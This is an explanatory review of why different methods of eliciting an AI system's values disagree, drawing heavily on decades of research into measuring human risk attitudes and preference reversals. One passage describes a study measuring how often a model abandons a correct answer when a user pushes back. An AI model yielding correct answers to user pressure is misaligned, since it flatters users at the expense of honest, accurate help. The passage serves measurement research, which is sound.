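# Why different elicitation methods disagree about an AI system's values

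## What a value profile is and the main ways to obtain one

A value profile is a summary of what an AI system appears to prioritise, usually a score or rank for each of several named values, such as honesty, privacy or autonomy. Researchers and developers make these profiles for large language models, the systems behind chatbots and software agents, because the models' instructions often do not settle questions that arise in use, such as whether to tell a user an unwelcome truth or how much of a stranger's personal information to share. They cannot measure a model's values directly, so they question the model or observe it working, then convert its answers or actions into a measure of preference. A procedure for doing this is called an elicitation method.

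Different elicitation methods often give different profiles of the same model. The same problem arises with people. *The risk elicitation puzzle revisited* (Holzmeister and Stefan, 2021) reviews more than fifty years of evidence that a person's measured attitude to risk can vary with the method. How much the disagreement matters for a language model depends partly on what a profile should describe.

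### Attributing values to a language model

For measurement purposes, a model's value is a pattern in what it endorses, chooses or does. Saying that a model values honesty in this sense implies nothing about inner experience. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers similarly describes language models as having "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires", meaning that we can interpret their behaviour as if they believed and wanted things, whether or not they actually do.

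Working definitions in the research literature are similarly cautious, but they differ in what they count as a value. *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) defines a value as any normative consideration that appears to influence a model's reply to a subjective question, so "clarity" and "professionalism" count as values. *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) reserves the word for preferences that reflect general principles, such as preferring outcomes that are good for the world, and does not assume that a model pursues a value in every context. *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour* (2026) defines values as behavioural traits that a model can express in text. Two profiles can therefore differ simply because their compilers started from different lists of values.

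If a value is only a pattern, giving it a name and a number needs some justification. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) offers a workable standard for the related case of belief. Smolin and Wilder gave each model 16 differently worded requests about each of 500 cases, in three domains: kidney-disease screening, the hidden-role game Werewolf, and forecasts of social science experiments. They used some of the answers to infer a single number per case, meant to represent the model's degree of belief, and then used that number to predict the remaining answers. The predictions ranked the held-out answers correctly roughly 80 to 95% of the time for highly capable models, but did much worse for weaker ones. The same standard suits values. There is little reason to report an honesty score computed from some of a model's answers if it does not help to predict the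 others.

It can also be unclear whose values a profile describes. Smolin and Wilder distinguish between the underlying model, a single running conversation, and the model while it plays a particular persona. A profile taken under one set of background instructions describes the model under those instructions, and broader claims require further evidence.

### Five elicitation methods

With a rating scale, the model reports how strongly it agrees with a statement, such as "I tend to tell users the truth even when it will disappoint them," from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Nothing stops it from giving every statement the top rating. Many studies have given models questionnaires written for people, but some of the items suit models poorly. A standard inventory of human values, for example, includes an item about enjoying life's pleasures and wanting to be spoiled. For *An LLM-Native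 Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) instead wrote 300 items about observable behaviors of language models, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unwanted disclaimers. The items use "I tend to" and avoid "I feel". A model can also rate a possible reply instead of itself. In *STONIC*, Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026) showed models a situation with one candidate response and asked for one of six phrases expressing degrees of endorsement.

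A forced-choice question makes the model pick one of two options, with no tie, abstention or "it depends", such as "When they conflict, which should come first, (A) honesty or (B) privacy? Reply with one letter." The researcher asks about every pair of values, then ranks the values by how often each one won. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) did this with 16 values. It also used 3,000 written dilemmas in which the model picks an action and each action favours certain values, and scored the wins and losses with Elo ratings, as in chess. Economists would call the abstract answers stated preferences (what a respondent says it prefers in general) and the dilemma answers revealed preferences (what its choices in concrete situations imply). Forced choice produces a winner even where the model has no settled preference. When Mahajan and colleagues added the replies "Equal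 Preference" and "Depends" to the abstract comparisons, the models gave one of the two between 48% and 100% of the time.

Pricing measures a preference by what the model would give up for it, normally money. One version asks directly for the largest acceptable amount. Another infers the amount from answers to simpler questions, such as "The user would wait 60 minutes longer and receive €20. Do you accept on the user's behalf?" *Cash or Comfort?* (2025) varied the payment from ten cents to €1,000 and defined the price as the payment that a model accepts half the time. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) had models choose between 240 pairs of hotel rooms that differed in view, floor, price and other features. They then used a statistical model to estimate how much weight each feature carried in the choices. Dividing the weight on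 a harbour view by the weight on a dollar of cost gives the implied price of the view. This worked for large models, but smaller ones tended to pick whichever room came first or appeared to prefer paying more, and a price computed from such choices is meaningless. Hotel rooms and waiting times are also much easier to price than honesty, so the evidence from this method is mostly about goods rather than principles.

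The fourth method infers values from free text. The model gets an ordinary request, for example "My job has turned out to be nothing like the role I was hired for. What should I do?", and a reader or a second model labels the values that the reply displays. Advice to reshape the role on one's own initiative would count towards "personal agency". Huang and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, applied this method to 308,210 real conversations with Claude and found 3,307 distinct values. The most common were "helpfulness" (23.4% of conversations) and "professionalism" (22.9%). Human reviewers judged the labels accurate 98.8% of the time. However, how often a value appears depends heavily on what users bring up. For example, "healthy boundaries" appears disproportionately in relationship advice. The results also depend on the labeller. Chetvergov and colleagues ran five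 automatic scorers over the same answers, and one detected some value in 53% of the texts, while the other four did so in 96 or 97%.

Finally, one can infer values from what a model does, without asking about them. Betley and colleagues gave models estimation problems and tied a donation to the answer, along the lines of "How many spots are there on all living giraffes? If your figure is above 40 million, my friend and I will donate to a good cause." In a second version, the donation depends on a figure *below* 40 million. The number of spots is the same in both, so if the estimates shift towards whichever side helps the good cause, that is evidence of a preference. In an exploratory experiment, the same researchers found that models put more effort into completing a money transfer when they favoured the recipient. The absence of a shift is harder to interpret, because a model may not care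 about the cause, or it may care without letting that affect its estimate.

Some methods fall between asking a model about its values and observing its behaviour. A dilemma that begins "you are an AI managing a hospital's records" calls for an action, but the model only picks a letter and no record changes. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) makes a related criticism of earlier studies of model behaviour, because many of their tasks resemble questionnaires more than questions a user would really ask.

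### What it means for methods to agree

Method-invariance is the requirement that methods which should give the same answer do give it. Economists call it procedure invariance, and Holzmeister and Stefan define it for preferences as the requirement that normatively equivalent methods produce the same preference ordering. Rating honesty on its own and choosing honesty over privacy may not measure the same quantity. If they don't, the two methods aren't equivalent, and a mismatch between them doesn't violate invariance. Holzmeister and Stefan add that nobody can test invariance by itself, because comparing two methods assumes that the preference stayed the same between them, and testing whether a preference is stable across methods assumes that the methods are interchangeable.

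Reliability is how consistent a method's results are when it is repeated. The simplest check is to ask the same question again. Psychologists also use the word for internal consistency, which is how similar the answers are to different items about the same value. *Value Portrait* (2025) uses this second sense. The benchmark's internal consistency ranges from 0.76 to 0.96 depending on the value, above the customary minimum of 0.70. *Validity Without Ground Truth* (Alexander and Kling, 2026) raises a further concern for language models, which is that a developer may replace a model without changing its name, so that repeating the test later would measure a different system.

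Convergent validity is the extent to which different methods of measuring the same thing agree. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) made agreement between independent procedures a standard requirement in psychology. Procedures easily lose this independence when they share data. Alexander and Kling, for example, estimated prices from one set of model votes with two different formulas. The results broadly agreed, but they called this a weak test because both formulas used the same votes. An error in those votes could distort both results in the same way, so they would still agree.

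Predictive validity is how well a measure forecasts behaviour outside the test. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) test it by asking a model how often it would abandon a correct answer when a user pushes back. They then measure how often it does so on questions from many school and university subjects, and check whether the forecasts identify the subjects where it abandons correct answers most often. Criterion validity is a broader term for correspondence with any external standard, according to the review *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025).

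### Levels, rankings of values and rankings of models

"The methods agree" can mean at least three things, and a pair of methods may pass on one and fail on another.

Absolute levels agree when two methods give the same amount, such as the same price in dollars or the same rate of choosing privacy. Anyone setting a spending limit for a purchasing agent would need this strict form of agreement. *PriceBench* (2026), which tests models as booking agents, found that changing the prompt format altered the dollar figures and how sharply a model chose, but not the direction of its preferences. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, report something similar for investment choices. The order of preference stayed relatively stable across presentations, but the strength of preference changed.

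Two methods agree on how a model ranks its values when they put those values in the same order, even if their scores differ. Someone checking whether a model puts privacy ahead of helpfulness needs this kind of agreement.

A buyer comparing products needs to know how models rank on a given value, which can't be inferred from how values rank within each model. In an invented example, model X rates honesty 4.8 and care 4.6 on a five-point scale, while model Y rates them 4.2 and 4.0. In forced choices, honesty beats care 60% of the time for X and 90% for Y. Both methods put honesty above care in both models, but X looks more committed to honesty in the ratings and Y does in the choices. Forced choice is prone to this kind of reversal because every win for one value is a loss for another. If every pair of values is compared equally often, the average win rate is one half for every model, so a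 high score for honesty only means high relative to the other values on the list. Contreras found a real disagreement about how models rank within a single questionnaire, where direct statements and short multiple-choice scenarios aimed at the same tendency put 25 models in unrelated orders, with an average correlation of −0.067.

Researchers usually express agreement between two rankings as a rank correlation. The most common one, Spearman's, is 1 when the rankings are identical, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 when they are unrelated. The following invented example uses four values. *Constitutional Value Potentials* (2026) defines honesty as being truthful and open about uncertainty, privacy as protecting personal information, and autonomy as preserving the user's informed choice. The fourth value, care, here means attention to the user's wellbeing. Suppose that three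 methods rank these values for one model as follows.

| Value (invented data) | Rank by ratings | Rank by choices | Rank by free text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Privacy | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Care | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Autonomy | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The rank correlation between two methods is 1 − 6S / (n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of values and S is the sum of the squared differences in each value's rank. For four values, this is 1 − S/10. Ratings and choices differ by one place on privacy and one on care, so S is 2 and the correlation is 0.8. Between ratings and free text, honesty and privacy each move one place and care moves two, so S is 1 + 1 + 4 = 6 and the correlation is 0.4. Choices and free text differ only in the order of honesty and care, so the correlation is again 0.8.

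These figures look more impressive than they are. Four values can stand in only 24 orders, and four of those orders correlate at 0.8 or better with any given ranking, so a random shuffle would do as well one time in six. It would reach 0.4 or better nine times in 24. Longer lists make a high correlation harder to get by luck. A correlation also gives no special weight to the top of the list, though in this example the free text disagrees with the other two methods about which value comes first, which may be the one thing a reader wanted to know. (The invented pattern is not far-fetched: across 17 model configurations, Chetvergov and colleagues found median rank correlations of 0.73 between ratings and choices, 0.43 between ratings and free text, and 0.50 between choices and free text.)

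### How questioning a model differs from questioning a person

Contreras put every item to every model 30 times, each time in a fresh conversation, and averaged the results. A model in a fresh conversation has no memory of its earlier answers, so it can't repeat them for consistency or change them out of boredom, as a person asked the same question 30 times might.

The answers vary because a model chooses its words partly at random. It scores each possible next piece of text and draws one, with better odds for higher scores. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. Buchanan and Foster show that this rule has the same form as a standard economic model of choice, in which a person picks the option with the greatest utility plus some random disturbance. If only the replies A and B are possible, the probability of A is 1 / (1 + e^(−g/t)), where g is A's score minus B's and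 t is the temperature. A gap of 1 produces A about 73% of the time at temperature 1 and about 62% at temperature 2. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of A approaches 100% for any positive gap, so the answers no longer show how strong the preference is. If a developer has released the model's internal weights, researchers can read the scores directly instead of sampling, which they can't do with a human subject.

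Thirty answers from one model can't be treated as answers from thirty respondents. Reusens and colleagues treat a model's answers as draws from a single distribution, so they fit one set of preferences per model and setting, whereas a study of hotel guests would allow for tastes that differ between guests. More draws estimate the model's answer to one exact prompt more precisely, but they don't show whether that answer would change if the options were reordered. Chetvergov and colleagues found that an option's position significantly affected the choice in all 18 configurations with enough usable data to test it.

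People and models also differ in whether they have money at stake. Holzmeister and Stefan paid their 198 participants an average of €21.35, based on one of four tasks drawn at random, so any choice could affect what a participant earned. For a model, a price is just another number in the prompt. Alexander and Kling, who gave six models a published survey on the value of cleaner rivers, note that "the model never pays", so they could not compare the models' answers with real payments, as economists sometimes can with people. Instead, they cast each model as an adviser to a household. In that role, recommending that the household pay less for a policy that delivers strictly more is a mistake, whereas a person who gives the same answer for themselves may just be confused.

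## What decades of measuring human attitudes to risk have shown

Attitude to risk is a useful comparison for AI value profiles because researchers have measured it in so many ways, often in the same people. *A Non-Parametric Test of Risk Aversion* (Goeree and García-Pola, 2023) cites a count of more than a hundred methods. Economists and psychologists devised most of them, but they define risk somewhat differently. As *Risk Preference* (Mata, Frey and colleagues, 2018) explains, economists usually mean variation in a choice's payoff, whether up or down, while psychologists usually mean behaviour that is rewarding but may end in harm, such as drug use. A person could therefore seek risk in one sense and avoid it in the other.

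### The main instruments

The simplest instrument is a single question. The German Socio-Economic Panel, a long-running household survey, asks people to rate themselves on a scale from avoiding risks to being willing to take them in general. Other questions concern one area of life, such as how likely the respondent would be to go white-water rafting when the river is high. Researchers call these propensity measures. They take seconds to complete, but respondents gain or lose nothing by their answers, and sceptics dismiss them as "cheap talk".

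Frequency measures are questions about what people have done, such as "How many cigarettes do you smoke per day?" The answers are still self-reports, but they concern specific acts that someone else could in principle check. They also reflect opportunity, since a person who is willing to drive recklessly can't do so without a car.

Behavioural measures give everyone the same task and usually pay according to the result. In the balloon-pumping task, each pump of a simulated balloon adds a little money, which the participant keeps if they stop before the balloon bursts and loses if it bursts first. The score is the average number of pumps. Another common task is a single choice from a menu of gambles. Holzmeister and Stefan offered six coin flips. The safest paid €9 whichever way the coin fell, the next paid €7.50 or €12, and the rest paid €6 or €15, €4.50 or €18, €3 or €21, and nothing or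 €24. The average payout rises from €9 to €12 over the first five gambles, so a person who picks the second gives up average earnings for a narrower spread. The sixth has the same average as the fifth but a wider spread, so it appeals only to someone who doesn't mind risk or enjoys it.

### Working through the Holt and Laury list

Economists' standard instrument is a list of ten choices that Charles Holt and Susan Laury published in 2002. Each choice is between option A, which pays $2.00 or $1.60, and option B, which pays $3.85 or $0.10. In the first choice, each option has a 10% chance of paying its larger prize. That chance rises by 10 percentage points with each choice, until the larger prize is certain in the tenth.

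In row k, then, the average payoff in dollars is 1.60 + 0.04k for A and 0.10 + 0.375k for B.

| Row | Chance of the larger prize | Average payoff of A ($) | Average payoff of B ($) | A minus B ($) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1.640 | 0.475 | 1.165 |
| 2 | 20% | 1.680 | 0.850 | 0.830 |
| 3 | 30% | 1.720 | 1.225 | 0.495 |
| 4 | 40% | 1.760 | 1.600 | 0.160 |
| 5 | 50% | 1.800 | 1.975 | −0.175 |
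| 6 | 60% | 1.840 | 2.350 | −0.510 |
| 7 | 70% | 1.880 | 2.725 | −0.845 |
| 8 | 80% | 1.920 | 3.100 | −1.180 |
| 9 | 90% | 1.960 | 3.475 | −1.515 |
| 10 | 100% | 2.000 | 3.850 | −1.850 |

A risk-neutral person, who cares only about the average payoff, chooses A in the first four rows and switches to B at the fifth. Anyone who stays with A for longer gives up some average payoff for safety. In row 6, for example, choosing A gives up an average of 51 cents. The last row checks attention, because it offers a choice between a certain $2.00 and a certain $3.85. In Holzmeister and Stefan's version, nine of the 198 participants took the smaller sum.

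To turn the switching row into a number, researchers normally assume a formula for utility, or how much a sum of money is worth to the person. The usual choice is u(x) = x^(1−r) / (1−r), where x is the sum and r measures risk aversion. A person with r = 0 is risk neutral. At r = 0.5, utility is proportional to the square root of the money. The average square root in row 6 is about 1.35 for A and 1.30 for B, so a person with r = 0.5 still prefers A. In row 7 it is 1.37 for A and 1.47 for B, so the person switches. Six choices of A therefore fit an r of 0.5 and a range of values around it.

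Read this way, the list makes most people look risk averse. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) reports that 56 to 81% of participants in Holt and Laury's own studies did, depending on the conditions. Goeree and García-Pola object that this result comes largely from the formula. In economic theory, a risk-averse person has a concave utility function, meaning that each additional dollar is always worth less to them than the one before. The formula allows only curves that bend the same way throughout, so it classifies anyone who switches late as risk averse. Without the formula, the switching row shows only roughly how a person values the two middle prizes compared with the largest and the smallest, and every row also fits some utility functions that are not concave.

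Goeree and García-Pola used larger prizes, $21 or $16 for option A and $38.50 or $1 for option B. Suppose a person values $16 and $21 almost equally, at 0.55 and 0.57 on a utility scale where $1 is 0 and $38.50 is 1. This person would choose A five times and count as risk averse. Suppose they are then offered either $21 for certain or a gamble with a two-in-nine chance of $38.50 and $16 otherwise. The gamble also averages $21, but its expected utility is 0.65, compared with 0.57 for the certain $21, so they would gamble. The same person who avoids risk when they could end up with $1 would therefore seek it when the worst outcome is $16.

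Goeree and García-Pola tested whether people have concave utility, using an old theorem that anyone who does will always prefer a gamble to a more spread-out version with the same average. Their 72 participants first completed the Holt and Laury list, where 69.4% made at least five safe choices. In each of six cases, they then made two comparisons between a gamble and a more spread-out version. Participants chose the narrower gamble both times in only 29.6% of cases, compared with the 25% expected from tossing a coin. The figure was 29.7% among those the list had classed as risk averse.

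Expected utility theory implies that people should give the same pattern of answers in all six cases of the new test, but only two did. A lack of correlation with the list may therefore partly reflect erratic answers. The list might still rank people sensibly from bold to cautious. But the claim that most people are risk averse is about their level of caution, and measuring that level requires an assumption that can't be tested with the ten choices.

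### How far the measures agree

The largest comparison so far is *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2025). It pooled the individual answers of 579,114 respondents from 33 long-running panels, covering 358 measures of attitude to risk. Across all available pairs, the average correlation between two measures was 0.17. At that correlation, one measure accounts for about 3% of the variation in the other (0.17 squared).

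Measures of the same kind agreed with each other somewhat more closely. Bagaïni and colleagues also estimated each kind's reliability from how consistent people's answers were when the panels repeated the questions.

| Kind of measure | Reliability | Average correlation with others of the same kind |
|---|---|---|
| Propensity | 0.61 | 0.41 |
| Frequency | 0.60 | 0.21 |
| Behavioural | 0.25 | 0.20 |

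Correlations between different kinds of measure were around 0.1 or lower, so how people describe their attitude to risk and what they choose in a lottery task barely predict each other.

Reliability varied widely around these averages. For frequency questions, it ranged from 0.18 for ethical matters to 0.91 for smoking. The high figure for smoking is unsurprising, because smoking is a habit and people know whether they have it. The low figure for behavioural tasks is more surprising. More items normally make a measure more reliable, and most of these tasks combine many choices, while most of the self-report measures are a single question.

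Bagaïni and colleagues found that differences in reliability accounted for less than 1% of the variation in the correlations between measures, even though a noisy task that gives inconsistent results can hardly agree with another measure. Whether two measures were of the same kind accounted for more (7.5%), as did whether they dealt with the same area of life (11.2%). All the factors they considered together accounted for only 27.6% of the variation.

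The comparison somewhat disadvantages the behavioural tasks. Bagaïni and colleagues sorted the measures into 14 areas of life, and the behavioural ones covered only four, all to do with money. There is no strong reason to expect someone's choices in a lottery to correlate with their answers about drinking. However, the results were similar when they repeated the analysis with all the behavioural measures in a single financial area.

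The earlier review by Mata and colleagues found that when people answer the same self-report question five years apart, the two sets of answers correlate at about 0.5. For lottery choices the correlation is about 0.2, with considerable uncertainty. For major personality traits it is about 0.6 over ten years, so self-reported attitude to risk is only a little less stable than a trait such as extraversion.

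### The case for a common trait

Weak correlations between individual measures don't rule out a common trait. If each measure reflects a little of the trait and a lot of other things, a large enough set of measures could still reveal it. Intelligence researchers found their general factor in much this way. Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017) tried the same with risk in *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*. They had 1,507 adults aged 20 to 36 spend a day in Basel or Berlin completing 39 measures: 22 propensity, eight frequency and nine behavioural.

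The results at first looked as discouraging as the meta-analysis. The average correlation was 0.06 between propensity and behavioural measures, and only 0.08 among the behavioural measures themselves. Frey and colleagues also ranked all the participants on each behavioural measure and averaged each person's ranks. These averages would vary widely if some people were consistently bolder than others, but they varied barely more than averages of random rankings would.

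Frey and colleagues then fitted a statistical model in which one general factor, which they call R, could affect every measure directly, while narrower factors captured what particular groups of measures still had in common. The model explained 31% of the variance in the answers, and R accounted for 61% of that, or about 19% of the total. R was also very stable over time. When 109 of the participants came back after six months, their two R scores correlated at 0.85, compared with an average of 0.68 for the individual propensity measures.

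The general factor R is the best evidence that people have a general attitude to risk. It links what they say about quite different areas of life, including their reports of real activities such as smoking. But it explained little or none of the variance in the behavioural tasks. Some of the lottery tasks shared a separate, narrow factor, which was much less stable than R. Correcting for unreliability raised the correlations, but the gap between self-reports and behavioural tasks remained.

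R connects only self-reports, so it could partly reflect how people answer questionnaires. If some people like to think of themselves as daring, or favour the upper end of a scale, they will score high on many questionnaires regardless of how they handle risk. Psychologists call this method variance, meaning differences in scores that come from how a question is asked rather than from what it is meant to measure. Frey and colleagues cite research on impulsivity, a related trait, in which descriptions by people who know the person correlate at about 0.5 with self-reports but only about 0.1 with behavioural tasks. These descriptions don't depend on the person's own answering habits, so self-reports of impulsivity must contain some real information. It is less certain that this holds to the same degree for R. Questionnaires used to build a value profile can likewise agree with one another, and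 agree again six months later, without giving any information about how the same respondent acts in a task.

### Why "inconsistent" may be the wrong word

Most of these studies compare how different measures rank people. Holzmeister and Stefan looked at whether each person's choices fit a single attitude to risk. Besides the six coin flips and a version of the Holt and Laury list, their participants made a series of choices between one gamble and various sure sums. They also did a "bomb" task, in which they could collect up to 100 boxes worth €0.50 each, knowing that one box contained a bomb that would destroy all their earnings from the task. A risk-neutral person would collect 50 boxes.

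Correlations can mislead here, as Holzmeister and Stefan show with a made-up example. Half the participants take 60 boxes and choose the third coin flip, and the other half take 70 boxes and choose the fourth. The rank correlation between the tasks is a perfect 1, yet everyone is risk seeking in the first task, because they take more than 50 boxes, and risk averse in the second.

They therefore used the utility formula above to convert each choice into the range of r values that could have produced it, then counted how many of the six pairs of tasks had overlapping ranges. A person with one fixed attitude who never made a mistake would score six. Simulated participants who chose at random scored 1.3 on average, and the real participants scored 2.8. In another simulation, Holzmeister and Stefan drew each answer separately from the real participants' answers to that task, so a simulated person's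 choices in different tasks were unrelated. These scores were similar to the real ones.

The tasks have something in common, so the data don't show that people lack a general attitude to risk. Answers to different tasks correlated at between 0.22 and 0.37, whereas independently drawn answers would be uncorrelated. Counting overlaps is too coarse a method to detect this relationship.

Researchers call this pattern the "risk elicitation puzzle", after a 2017 study of that name by Pedroni and colleagues. According to Holzmeister and Stefan, it found substantial variation across six tasks even after accounting for measurement error and participants' skill with numbers. Mata and colleagues add that describing people's choices with the parameters of formal decision theories did not make the tasks agree any better.

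After each task, Holzmeister and Stefan also asked participants to rate how risky their decision had been, from 1 to 7. Someone with a fixed attitude to risk, who could express it equally well in every task, should give about the same rating each time. Instead, average ratings followed almost exactly the same pattern as the choices. Participants took the most risk in the coin flips, where the estimated r for the whole group was 0.39, and the least in the choices between a gamble and a sure sum, where it was 0.84. Poor understanding did not explain the variation, since people who were better with numbers, or who understood the tasks better, were no more stable across them.

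Holzmeister and Stefan conclude that "inconsistent" is the wrong description. They draw on the economist Amartya Sen, who pointed out that choices are not statements and can't contradict each other on their own. Calling two choices inconsistent assumes that the person has a single stable attitude and that both tasks measure it. If both assumptions hold, the participants either failed to notice that they were taking different amounts of risk or knowingly went against their own preferences. The ratings count against the first explanation, and the second is hard to believe. It is more plausible that one of the assumptions is false, although the experiment, like any test of method-invariance, can't show which.

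One weakness in this argument is that participants gave the ratings straight after making their choices. Someone who picked a gamble on a whim could still see afterwards that it was risky. The ratings are therefore good evidence that people understood what they had chosen, but weaker evidence that they had meant to take more risk in one task than in another. Holzmeister and Stefan do mention an experiment by Dulleck and colleagues in which only about 13% of participants wanted to change their decision when given the chance, which suggests that most such choices are not mistakes. At the least, someone who finds that two methods disagree needs a further argument before blaming the respondent.

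### Which measures predict behaviour

When methods disagree, it seems natural to trust the one that best predicts what people do elsewhere, but few studies have checked the methods' predictions against objective records. Mata and colleagues found no sign that behavioural tasks predict better than self-reports, even though the tasks involve decisions for real money. Self-reports of attitude to risk and related traits, and reports by acquaintances, have predicted outcomes such as teenage pregnancy, drug use and financial security, even after allowing for intelligence and social background.

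Schneider and Sutter (2026), in *Risk Preferences and Field Behavior*, offer an explanation of why a crude survey question can do better than a careful experiment. They studied 658 pupils aged 10 to 21 at four German schools. Each pupil made 18 choices between a sure sum and a coin flip. Schneider and Sutter used these choices to reconstruct the pupil's utility curve without assuming a formula for it, which avoids the objection to the Holt and Laury list. From the curve they calculated ordinary risk aversion and two less familiar attitudes, prudence and temperance.

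Prudence is a preference for facing an unavoidable risk when one is better off. Suppose a pupil will receive either 50 or 100 taler (the experiment's currency) with equal chances, and must add a coin flip for plus or minus 20 taler to one of those outcomes. The prudent choice is to add it to the 100, where a loss hurts less. Both choices have the same average and variance, so ordinary risk aversion doesn't determine which one the pupil prefers. Temperance is a preference for not facing two independent risks in the same situation.

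Risk aversion was related to taking precautions, to environmentally friendly habits and to whether a pupil would like a competitive income, but not to health or financial decisions. Prudence was strongly related to health behaviour, especially to addictive habits such as compulsive smartphone use, and both prudence and temperance were related to financial decisions. A researcher who had measured only risk aversion would have concluded that teenagers' attitudes to risk are unrelated to their health.

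The general survey question was related to more of these behaviours than experimental risk aversion was. Schneider and Sutter found that answers to it correlated with prudence and temperance about as strongly as with risk aversion. So the question predicts well partly because it picks up more than researchers thought it measured, which would also help explain why it agrees so poorly with lottery tasks.

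A second study shows the limits of the general question. In *General risk preference comes up short when predicting risk-taking frequency*, Asp, Abed and Millroth (2026) surveyed 760 adults, mostly in Sweden. They asked 19 questions about behaviours ranging from smoking, gambling and traffic offences to missed deadlines and betrayed secrets, and combined the answers into one score for how often a person takes risks. They then compared 65,536 statistical models, one for every combination of 16 possible predictors.

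Impulsivity was the strongest predictor of the score (standardised coefficient 0.34), followed by sensation seeking (0.20) and attraction to health risks (0.19). Attraction to social risks and being male also predicted it. General attraction to risk predicted the score when Asp and colleagues tested it alone, but added nothing once the other variables were in the model. They later divided the questions into five narrower scores, for areas such as health, safety and money, and general attraction to risk did not predict any of them.

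This does not necessarily contradict the general factor that Frey and colleagues extracted, because the questionnaires behind that factor included scales for sensation seeking and impulsivity. Asp and colleagues may have divided up much the same trait and found that some of its parts predict better than a direct question about the whole. Some overlap between predictor and outcome is also likely, since procrastinating and starting arguments are close to what people mean by impulsive. Asp and colleagues answer that impulsivity predicted economic and health risks too. A more basic limitation is that both 2026 studies rely on what people said about their own behaviour. Self-reports have an advantage in predicting other self-reports, and researchers have hardly begun to make the comparison with bank records or hospital visits that would settle the question.

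### Calibrating an AI agent to its user

The same measurements have a practical use in AI, because a software agent that books travel or invests money for someone has to decide how much risk to take on that person's behalf. Clatterbuck and colleagues distinguish proxy agents from off-the-shelf tools. A proxy agent should copy its user's attitude to risk, so someone has to measure that attitude. An off-the-shelf tool has a risk attitude that its developer has chosen or tightly limited, and users pick one much as they would pick a cautious or an aggressive pension fund.

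For a proxy, Clatterbuck and colleagues match three sources of information about users to three ways of adjusting a model. Developers can put users' descriptions of their own attitude to risk into the model's instructions. They can train the model to imitate users' recorded behavior. Or they can ask users to choose between pairs of options, and train the model to predict and satisfy those preferences. The third method is the most common way of training language models on human feedback, and it closely resembles the lottery tasks. After reviewing the research on people, Clatterbuck and colleagues recommend the first two, because lottery choices are unreliable and hypothetical choices are a poor guide to real ones.

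Later evidence mostly supports self-reports. Bagaïni and colleagues confirm that they are far more reliable than behavioural tasks, and the 2026 studies give some reason to think that they reflect attitudes that matter in daily life. But Asp and colleagues' results suggest asking about risk in the area where the agent will work, since a user's general willingness to take risks is a weak basis for deciding how tight a flight connection to book.

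A self-report also leaves the agent without a usable quantity. It can show that one user is bolder than another, but a 7 on a ten-point scale can't be converted into the amount of money the user would give up to avoid a gamble. Lottery tasks do produce such a figure, but it depends on the task. Holzmeister and Stefan's two most extreme estimates of r come from the same group of people. The formula can be applied with each estimate to a coin flip between €100 and €1,000, which is worth €550 on average. With the estimate from the six coin flips, an agent would exchange the gamble for any sure sum above about €461. With the estimate from the choices between a gamble and a sure sum, it would accept anything above about €352. The most it would give up on average to avoid the gamble is therefore about €89 with the first estimate and €198 with the second.

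One way round this is to put the choice in terms of the job itself. Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest that a travel agent could offer a choice between a route that takes 14 hours with probability 0.4 and 16 hours otherwise, and one that takes 8 hours with probability 0.4 and 20 hours otherwise. Both average 15.2 hours, so a user who prefers one of them reveals something about their attitude to risk and not just to speed. But the choice is still hypothetical, and Holt and Laury found that people were more cautious when they would really receive the payoffs than when they only imagined them. Raising the stakes increased their caution only when the money was real. An agent that learns from imagined trips may therefore take bigger chances than its user would, particularly on expensive trips.

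## Choosing and pricing: reversals in people and in language models

Two risk tasks can disagree simply because they use different gambles. A preference reversal is harder to explain away, because both answers concern the same two gambles. Suppose one gamble, called a P-bet for its high probability of winning, gives an 80% chance of $10. The other, called a $-bet for its large prize, gives a 20% chance of $40. Each pays $8 on average. A person shows a preference reversal if they choose the P-bet over the $-bet but set a higher selling price on the $-bet, for example at least $12, compared with $7 for the P-bet.

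Either ranking would be reasonable on its own, since a cautious person might well prefer the P-bet and a bold one the $-bet. But in standard theories of decision-making, the same preferences determine both the choice and the prices, so one person shouldn't give both rankings.

### The original experiments

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, set out to produce this pattern. They had already found that people choose between gambles mainly by the chances of winning, but price them mainly by the sums they could win or lose. They therefore expected to be able to construct pairs of gambles that people would rank one way when choosing and the other way when pricing.

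In the first experiment, 173 male students chose between bets in pairs. In one pair, the P-bet offered a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, and the $-bet offered a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Each of these bets is worth about $3.95 on average. About an hour later, the students saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell a ticket to play each one, imagining they owned it. They had chosen the P-bet about half the time, and 127 of them (73%) always reversed, putting a higher price on the $-bet in every pair where they had chosen the P-bet. Indifference doesn't explain the reversals, because the students also rated how strongly they preferred each bet they chose, from 1 to 4, and the average for P-bets was 3.10 when they later reversed and 3.06 when they didn't.

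People who imagine selling something may ask for too much out of habit. In the second experiment, 66 students instead gave the most they would pay to play each bet. Prices for $-bets fell from an average of $3.56 above the average payoff in the first experiment to 4 cents below it. Reversals became less common but did not disappear.

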